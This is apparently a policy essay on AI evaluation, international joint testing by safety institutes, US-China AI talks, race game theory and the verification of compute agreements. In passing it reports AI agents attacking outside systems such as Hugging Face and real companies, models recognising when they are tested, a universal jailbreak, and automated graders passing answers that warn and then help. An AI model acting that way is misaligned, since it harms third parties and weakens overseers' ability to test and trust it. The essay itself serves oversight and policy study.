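Alfour's claim that evaluations don't affect releases held up rather well in 2026 for outside evaluations, which are the ones he is criticising. UK AISI's findings didn't keep Astra from the public, though OpenAI says it fixed some of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring. OpenAI's own tests had larger effects, leading it to delay Astra and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

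The case that evaluations inform people is stronger. Torchbearer Community, which Alfour co-founded, grants that much of what the public knows about scheming and AI's help with biological weapons comes from evaluators who got access and published what they found. One reader of Alfour's essay worries that even accurate information can mislead, because telling people that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may leave them too relaxed about the next model.

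Evaluations can also make it easier to pass a law. Another reader argues that legislators prefer to require something that already exists, so working evaluators let them turn a voluntary practice into a compulsory one. Illinois, for example, could hardly require annual audits if nobody knew how to carry them out. A third reader compares AI with medicines. American drug makers did not have to prove that their products were effective as well as safe until 1962, after a public outcry over a specific disaster. By then, earlier laws had built up an agency that could enforce the rule.

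So the disagreement is partly about whether evaluations make strict laws more or less likely. Suppose evaluators catch a fraction s of dangerous models, and developers act on a fraction a of those findings. Evaluations then prevent s × a of the harm. Suppose also that a strict law would prevent a fraction L, and that the existence of evaluations lowers the chance of such a law by d. Ignoring any overlap, evaluations do more harm than good if:

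d × L > s × a

With made-up values of s = 80%, a = 50% and L = 90%, evaluations prevent 40% of the harm, and they are harmful overall only if they lower the chance of a strict law by more than 44 percentage points. If developers act on only one finding in ten, a drop of 9 points is enough. If evaluations make a law more likely, d is negative and Alfour's objection fails whatever the other numbers are.

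Nobody has measured d. Recent US history suggests that it is small or negative, since several bills would require outside review and lawmakers have cited the summer's incidents as a reason to act. However, those incidents were accidents during testing and training, and a real attack on another company may have moved legislators more than any evaluator's report would have. Alfour is right that evaluators shouldn't present their work as oversight while companies can ignore it, but attaching consequences to their findings is a better response than ceasing to look for danger.

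### Would mandatory audits come too early?

Other critics fear that the law will demand too much. Evaluation methods are immature, and a test that seems sensible when a legislature adopts it may be useless two years later. A statute written in 2024, for example, could have relied on a popular programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in 2026. Legal language can also make a rough measurement look more settled than it is. *The Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) warns that treating AI evaluations as "standards" can obscure important policy decisions. One such decision is how much risk the public should accept.

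Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, replies that even bad evaluations give some information if the people who receive it understand what the tests measured. He argues that the alternative is to rely on impressions or on the industry to regulate itself. His condition matters because a regulator that knows a test's weaknesses can treat a pass with caution, unless it has to approve every model that reaches a certain score.

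Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by writing the duty into the statute but not the test. The EU AI Act requires evaluation using up-to-date methods and leaves the details to a code that officials can revise. SB 53 leaves the methods to developers. This keeps the law flexible but lets companies choose tests that suit them, so someone independent still has to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

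The other worry is cost. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, says a patchwork of 50 state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete. A developer that had to satisfy several sets of auditors with different rules would waste effort, and a national standard could fix that. This is a stronger argument for a national standard than against audits themselves.

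For small companies, the burden depends mostly on the threshold at which the law applies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the level at which SB 53's main duties begin, but roughly a tenth for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. The objection is therefore stronger in Europe, where the threshold depends mainly on computing power and could in principle cover a company with very little revenue. A start-up that only builds products on someone else's model would face the lightest requirements under the FRONTIER Act and would have no duties under SB 53.

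## How do governments test AI models together?

Developers usually release a frontier model in many countries at once, but the institutes that test it are national. Governments have several reasons to share the work. Few people can do this kind of testing, and most of them work in a handful of rich countries. Safeguards may work differently in different languages, and no institute has native speakers of all of them. Separate tests also take up developers' time. If ten institutes tested a model one after another and each took the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend, the last would finish after 200 business days, when the model would probably be out of date. A government is also more likely to accept a foreign result if its own experts helped design the test.

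### From Bletchley to a network of ten

The United Kingdom and the United States founded their AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of such institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

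In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name that February, and the American one had dropped the word in June. (Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute just days before the network stopped using the term.)

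The network's stated purpose changed along with its name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the network's guidance as a way to promote trusted adoption of AI. NIST (2026), which houses the US centre, says the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The technical work changed less. The network's early exercises had already focused on test methods rather than on whether a particular model was dangerous, and the British institute, under its new name, published its findings on Astra's simulated attacks. NIST also dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, but the consortium still has a group on chemical and biological security, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

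However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint exercises published after July 2025. The network changed its name five months later, so its new focus explains the gap only in part, if at all.

### Three institutes, one test, different scores

The network has published three joint exercises.

| | Models | Tests | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
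| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 14, in the multilingual test | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Response to harmful requests; hacking | 10 | Singapore and UK; Australia and Japan repeated some tests |
| July 2025 | Two agents and two judges; two more models for hacking | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; hacking | 9 | Singapore, UK, EU and Australia; France and South Korea ran variations |

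The first exercise was a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 on an easy task, solving school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. Yet Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

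The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and to how their software picked the final answer out of its text. After they fixed both problems, Singapore's figure rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

This is the best evidence so far that joint testing is useful. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same mistake would have made a model look safer than it was, and an institute working alone might not have noticed.

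For the reading test, the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 with Britain's basic instructions and 77.5 with Singapore's, which included four examples. It scored 82.7 when the American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. None of these scores is wrong, but if several countries had adopted a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

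### What the languages added

In the second exercise, Singapore sent two downloadable models both harmful and harmless requests in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Another model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language did too.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of two models answered acceptably 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and jailbreak attempts worked best. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

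The automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, a user asked about DNA-testing a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The grader accepted the answer because of its warnings, but the human reviewer rejected it.

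Speaking a language wasn't always enough to test models in it. Canada translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some requests meant to test malicious use were no longer valid tests.

Britain led the hacking half of the exercise. Members had learned from the pilot and agreed on prompts and software before they started, which saved them time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

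### Agents made agreement harder

The third exercise tested agents. In the half that Singapore led, members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a request to post tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers passed the better agent on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, but they don't measure safety alone. An agent could also fail a harmless task because it couldn't use its tools, and roughly 30% of harmless tasks in English failed in execution. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages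 could be due to chance.

Two other models served as judges, and on average they disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, usually because they were too lenient. If all the second judge's mistakes had been lenient, they would have raised the weaker agent's pass rate from 23% to 51%. People also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

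In the hacking half, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia started from the same settings, then each varied some of them. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens led to almost no extra successes, though UK AISI has since found that newer models keep improving with far larger budgets.

Increasing the randomness of the output worsened one of the two models' results, but the official accounts differ on which. Seah and colleagues name Model E, while UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names Model F. One of the accounts presumably has the labels swapped, and outsiders can't check by repeating the test because the network hasn't identified the models.

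### Who holds the controls?

Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises. They distinguished the authority to decide what a test measures from control over the computers, funding and model access needed to run it. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

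Kenya's contribution grew. In the second exercise its staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Since Canada is rich and had a similar role, money alone doesn't explain the division of labour. The records don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

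This affects the quality of the tests as well as fairness between members. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has its own institute but isn't in the network, and Kenya had little control over the judges, so the people best able to spot the errors were in a poor position to correct them. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would probably make exercises slower, but more countries would be able to repeat a test by themselves.

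### Joint tests before release

All the models the network has named were available to download before it tested them. Britain and the United States went further in 2024 and tested unreleased models together, under an agreement they had made that April. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, mainly for skills in biology, hacking and software development. Each country's institute ran its own tests, and they published the findings jointly. The reports therefore covered more than either institute could have alone, but gave less indication of whether the two would have got the same score on the same test.

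Separate national tests have largely replaced this arrangement, with each institute now testing new models under its own agreements with developers. The United States did not take part in the network's third exercise.

The US government has also made decisions about releases on its own. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of its hacking abilities. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that the government had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release.

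### The first best-practice document

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It covers software-graded tests, mostly of ability, and assumes that the evaluator is using an existing set of questions. It builds on a draft by the US centre, so the US has influenced the network's methods even while taking less part in its exercises.

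Much of the advice would have helped in the pilot. Evaluators should score every model's answers the same way, but they may vary the prompts to get each model's best performance. They should keep full logs and record the model's version, provider and all settings. They should compare early results with published scores, because a provider may be running a degraded copy of the model. They should also check automated graders against human judgement on a sample of answers.

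The most specific advice is about elicitation. Evaluators should use a few questions for exploration, typically 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This split works badly for small test sets. Cybench, the set of hacking challenges used in the second and third exercises, has 40 tasks, which would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. A score of 50% on 10 tasks has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, though, and says the number of questions matters more.

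The document leaves out agents, safeguard tests, behaviour evaluations and studies of how much a model helps people. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and still get no help with the kind of test that revealed Astra attacking outside software projects, or with deciding how a government should respond to the score.

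Some of these gaps reflect real disagreement. When members met in San Diego in December 2025, they agreed on principles such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they left five questions open:

- whether evaluations should use risk models
- what evaluators should prioritise when money and time are short
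- which information they should share and which they should withhold
- how flexible a standard report should be
- how to test whole AI systems as well as models

By the time the network met in Seoul in July 2026, France had published a paper on priorities, Canada one on sharing information and Singapore one on testing systems. France suggests starting with the decision a test will inform and asking which results would change it. Canada favours openness about methods, except for details such as dangerous biological questions or ways around safeguards. These are individual members' views, and the network has not agreed on them. It plans to work on agents next, which is overdue because so many incidents in 2026 involved them.

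### Cooperation on evidence

Governments also cooperate by reviewing research together. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *International Report Maps AI Safety Landscape* (2026). It therefore draws on far more governments than the testing network does.

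The 2026 edition concludes that methods for managing AI risks remain fallible, even though many safeguards are improving. One reason is that some models recognise when they are being tested. A country without its own institute can learn from the report why a clean test result deserves caution. But the report reviews existing evidence and doesn't include new tests of models, and a yearly report soon falls behind. The second edition, for example, came out seven months before GPT-6 Astra.

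The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members also assess research rather than test models. The later summits have mostly served as meeting places for the network. It presented its second testing exercise at the Paris summit in February 2025, though the Trump administration had scrapped plans to send staff from the US institute. Network members planned to compare lessons again at the India summit a year later. None of these meetings gave the network power over developers.

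### Access without authority

The network can't make a developer hand over a model. The European Commission can demand to evaluate a model on the EU market, but it can't share that power with the other members. Even an institute with voluntary access may not get to finish its work. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version to confirm this, as Hashim reported, and help from a second government would not have changed that.

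The members also haven't agreed on what test result would make a model too dangerous to release. Shared methods would make their scores more comparable, and the pilot showed how much this is needed. But two governments could accept the same score and still disagree about whether the model should be released, because one tolerates more risk or has more to gain from the developer's success. A shared threshold would therefore require political as well as technical agreement.

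Most of the leading developers outside China are American, so the other nine members depend heavily on American companies, and increasingly on the US government, for access to models. A government that approves a new model's customers one by one could also keep the model from foreign testers. Britain has more influence than most members because its institute has expertise that developers want. Kenya has much less to offer developers in return for early access, though its people may use the same models.

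China is not part of the network. For now, this limits testing less than it otherwise would, because several Chinese companies let anyone download their models. Moonshot, for example, planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, its strongest model, in July 2026. Any institute can test such a model without the developer's permission, but nobody can recall it if the tests find serious problems.

Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that K3 was probably not yet good enough at hacking to be dangerous, and that Chinese companies are likely to stop releasing their best models' weights once those models are. It cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering restrictions on advanced models. Withholding the weights would make the models harder for criminals to get, but the network's members would then need China's cooperation to test Chinese models just as those models became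 dangerous.

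## Can rival powers agree on limits and check that they are kept?

The International Network helps friendly governments compare test results, but China, home to the American developers' closest rivals, isn't a member. Neither China nor the United States is likely to slow down for safety if it expects the other to use the time to get ahead. The two countries began official talks on AI in 2026. They have agreed to exchange some information but not to limit what anyone may develop, and they have no system for checking that such a limit is kept.

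### Why both sides hurry

A simple game shows how two developers can end up racing even though both would prefer not to. The numbers are only illustrative. Each developer chooses care or haste. Finishing ahead is worth 10, finishing level 5 and finishing behind 0. If at least one developer chooses haste, a disaster happens with probability p, and each then gets −20 instead of a payoff from the race. The table gives one developer's average payoff.

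| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 5 | −20p |
| Hurry | 10 − 30p | 5 − 25p |

If the rival takes care, a developer gets 10 − 30p by hurrying and 5 by taking care, so mutual care is stable only when the danger, p, is at least 1/6. If the rival hurries, the developer gets 5 − 25p by hurrying and −20p by taking care. Mutual haste is therefore also stable whenever p is below 1, although both developers would do better if both took care.

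Testing affects how likely the developers think a disaster is. If they think the chance is 10%, each gains by hurrying, whatever the other does. If tests convince them that the chance is 30%, neither wants to hurry alone. But the tests have to convince both. A developer that still thinks the chance is 5% will hurry, and the other then has a reason to follow. Honest testing can also make a race worse, since a result that lowers their estimate from 30% to 10% removes the incentive to be careful.

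Even when both accept that the danger is high, each has to trust the other. If a developer thinks its rival will take care with probability q, care pays better when:

q > (1 − p) / 5p

| Chance of disaster if anyone hurries | Trust needed for care to pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% |

Verification can supply that trust. It can also help when the danger is below 1/6, provided that it detects cheating early enough for the other side to catch up. At p = 10%, hurrying alone yields 7, but a developer whose rival notices and hurries too gets only 2.5. If the chance of being noticed in time is above 44%, cheating yields less on average than the 5 from mutual care, so fast checks can deter cheating even if they miss some of it.

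Fear of the rival raises the trust required. Suppose finishing behind is worth -10 instead of 0, because the loser expects the winner to dominate it. At a 30% chance of disaster, the trust needed rises from 47% to 72%.

### A published model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a richer version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

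Suppose two teams know that one of them leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team could win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Two teams that know they are tied give up safety entirely.

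Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. In the simpler game, information made care possible because it showed that a rival was taking precautions, which made it safer to take them too. Governments that want to calm a race should therefore be readier to exchange test methods and evidence of safeguards than their latest capability scores.

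Both models treat each country as a single player, but several American companies are also racing one another. A government that promises restraint has to be able to impose it on its companies.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, but did not set one up. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

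Trump and Xi took this up at the White House a few days later. They agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to continue the talks as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and to hold another session by November. China's statement, quoted in the security policy publication War on the Rocks (2026), put more emphasis on preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

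On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

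Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China said there would be more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes.

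The largest claims came the next day in Washington. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but didn't say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

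| What they announced | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Information | Who staffs it, what triggers an alert, what happens next |
| Regular dialogue | Information | Any published result |
| Exchange of testing practices | Information | Confirmation that it has begun |
| Human involvement in major military operations | A limit on use | A written text, definitions, checks |
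| "Joint guardrails" | Unclear | All details |

Nothing in the table limits how capable a model either country may build. The military understanding comes closest, but it concerns the use of AI in war and doesn't restrict what companies train in peacetime. It has a precedent in the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, as Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports.

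The two governments' stated positions explain why the talks have been limited to sharing information. China says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. On 1 December its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of using rules on chips and overseas computing to suppress Chinese AI, according to 蕭 in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. The American position is less consistent. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports, yet the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen he announced joint guardrails. He might regard a deal between two presidents as different from global regulation.

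George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that easy results could build trust (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The risk is that leaders keep choosing easier subjects and put off AI and chip controls.

### A channel can carry only what companies report

If the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had instead broken into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese officials might have seen it as an attack by the American government. A call to Washington could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts and procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

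But the attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alert until 19 July. An American official who took the call on 14 July could honestly have denied any American involvement. That denial would have been false, and the later correction would have looked like a lie. Anthropic's models broke into real companies as early as January, and the company found the first of these incidents only in July.

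An alert reaches the other side only if the developer notices the incident, the developer tells its government, and that government passes the warning on. If each step happened half the time (an invented figure), the other side would hear about one serious incident in eight. Diplomats control only the last step. Better monitoring would help developers notice incidents, and a legal duty to report would make them more likely to tell their government.

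The duty to report AI incidents is patchy in the United States. The White House accord doesn't include one, and California's SB 53 covers few kinds of incident and usually gives developers 15 days to report them to the state. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require serious cases to be reported within hours. But they were written for hacked or broken networks, so a model that merely ignored its instructions might not count as an incident.

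Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore also sees the private sector's absence from the proposed channel as a weakness. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The other side may not answer a hotline. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a better record. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, according to War on the Rocks.

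### China's own tests

China already makes many developers test their models before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must do a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and to test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

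This is a stronger check than anything in US federal law, but most of the 31 risks it covers concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. A pass mark that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for instructions on making a pathogen. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the dangers of training and internal deployment.

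China also has institutions that study those dangers. In February 2025 several of its research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes but is not a regulator. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

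The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the US–China AI dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The subject is promising because neither side would have to start from nothing or accept a limit on its capabilities. Each could keep its own law and still agree on, say, a minimum test of whether a system helps users make biological weapons. But each would have to rely on the other to apply the test honestly.

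### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Any agreed limit on development needs something that inspectors can check. Most proposals start with chips because training a frontier model takes so many. For example, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, an older chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size needs roughly 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw about 40 megawatts.

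*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could check a declared data centre. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and inspectors would count the chips and look for signs of tampering. They could then compare the site's expected power use with its actual use. If a site that should draw 40 megawatts drew 50, the extra 10 megawatts could power about 7,000 undeclared chips.

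Finding undeclared sites is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, records from companies that supply data-centre equipment, and inspections of suspect buildings. Inspectors could also compare a new data centre with its plans to check for hidden rooms, and leave cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips.

The trade dispute makes an honest count of chips less likely. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that before the November restrictions, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Inspectors working only in China would therefore miss a large share of this computing, and would need other countries'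 permission to inspect it. Companies would also have to admit to owning smuggled chips, which they would be unlikely to do while the United States was trying to cut off the supply. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips already in the country.

Counting chips also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in three years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small sites. If thousands of consumer devices could do the work, checks on specialised AI chips would miss it.

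### Checking what the chips are used for

Counting a country's chips shows how much training it could do, but not whether it is using them to run an existing model for customers or to train a more dangerous one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes continuous on-site verification and technical limits that would make the prohibited use impractical. Thousands of chips training one model must exchange large amounts of data quickly, whereas a small group of chips can answer customers' questions by itself. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within small groups and only slow ones between them.

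A bandwidth limit works best against the older kind of large training run. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers, and they exchange updates less often. Since that stage of training now adds much of a model's ability, a limit designed for earlier methods could let through some of the runs it was meant to prevent.

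Inspectors could check more directly by using training records. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a trace of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces to see whether they led from one saved state to the next. If 5% of the pieces were false, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. This only tests the runs the developer declares, so to find a secret run, inspectors would also have to account for all the time the chips were in use.

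Evaluators inside companies could fill some of the gaps, as METR's staff might now do at Anthropic. They can ask what a training run is for, and employees can tell them about runs missing from the records. But neither government is likely to admit the other's citizens to its best laboratories. Evaluators from a third country might be more acceptable, and sealed computing of the kind AVERI tried with Google would let them run agreed tests without seeing a model's weights.

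No single method has to catch every violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification. Some are built into the chips, some use separate monitoring devices, and some rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. But the checks might share a weakness. For example, a hidden site with undeclared chips would escape both the devices and the records at declared sites.

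Methods such as site visits, identifiers and power accounting could begin soon, but secure monitoring of what each chip does needs more research. In the simple game, a detection rate of 44% was enough at a 10% risk of disaster, so even early, imperfect checks could be worthwhile. But they must detect cheating within weeks or months, before the cheat gains a decisive lead.

### How far does the comparison with nuclear inspection hold?

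The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses many of the same methods. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, check the designs of facilities, and install seals and cameras. The comparison works well for hardware because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and come from few places. A frontier data centre is also hard to hide completely.

The comparison with nuclear inspections works less well for what inspectors are meant to prevent. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, because the danger of a model depends on how its developer trained it and what software surrounds it. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can also be copied. Anyone who has them can move the model across a border without moving any chips, and running it takes far less hardware than training it did.

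Nuclear inspection has sometimes failed. During the 1980s, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors such powers from the start.

The IAEA is also the wrong model politically, since it mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An agreement between the United States and China would be more like New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. But New START covered missiles and bombers, which governments owned and replaced slowly, while private companies own most frontier models and replace them every few months. The treaty expired in February 2026, and according to War on the Rocks, the great powers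 have little interest in new arms control.

A treaty without inspections might be worse than no treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after joining it, so countries that kept their promise were less safe than they believed. AI falls somewhere between the nuclear and biological cases, because large training runs leave physical traces but small ones and copied models may leave almost none.

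### Should rivals pace, halt, race or talk?

People who want to pace frontier development, including Amodei, also want to preserve the American lead. Lim and Kok quote his view that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports preserving the lead, since a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. But measures that widen the lead can also increase enmity. If new chip controls raised the lead in the model from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the level of safety the leader could maintain would stay at 0.5.

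Advocates of a halt think safeguards won't be ready in time at any such pace. In October 2025 a public statement signed by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. After the Shenzhen summit, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. The draft treaty would make such a ban international.

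A halt is easier to check than a speed limit in one respect, because inspectors only need to find a large training run, not judge whether it was careful enough. The draft treaty's permanent inspectors have a precedent in American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless a government inspector is present. But anyone who secretly breaks a halt gains more, because everyone else has stopped, and governments would have to give up enormous expected benefits. Both powers would have to believe that p is high, which current tests can't establish for systems nobody has built.

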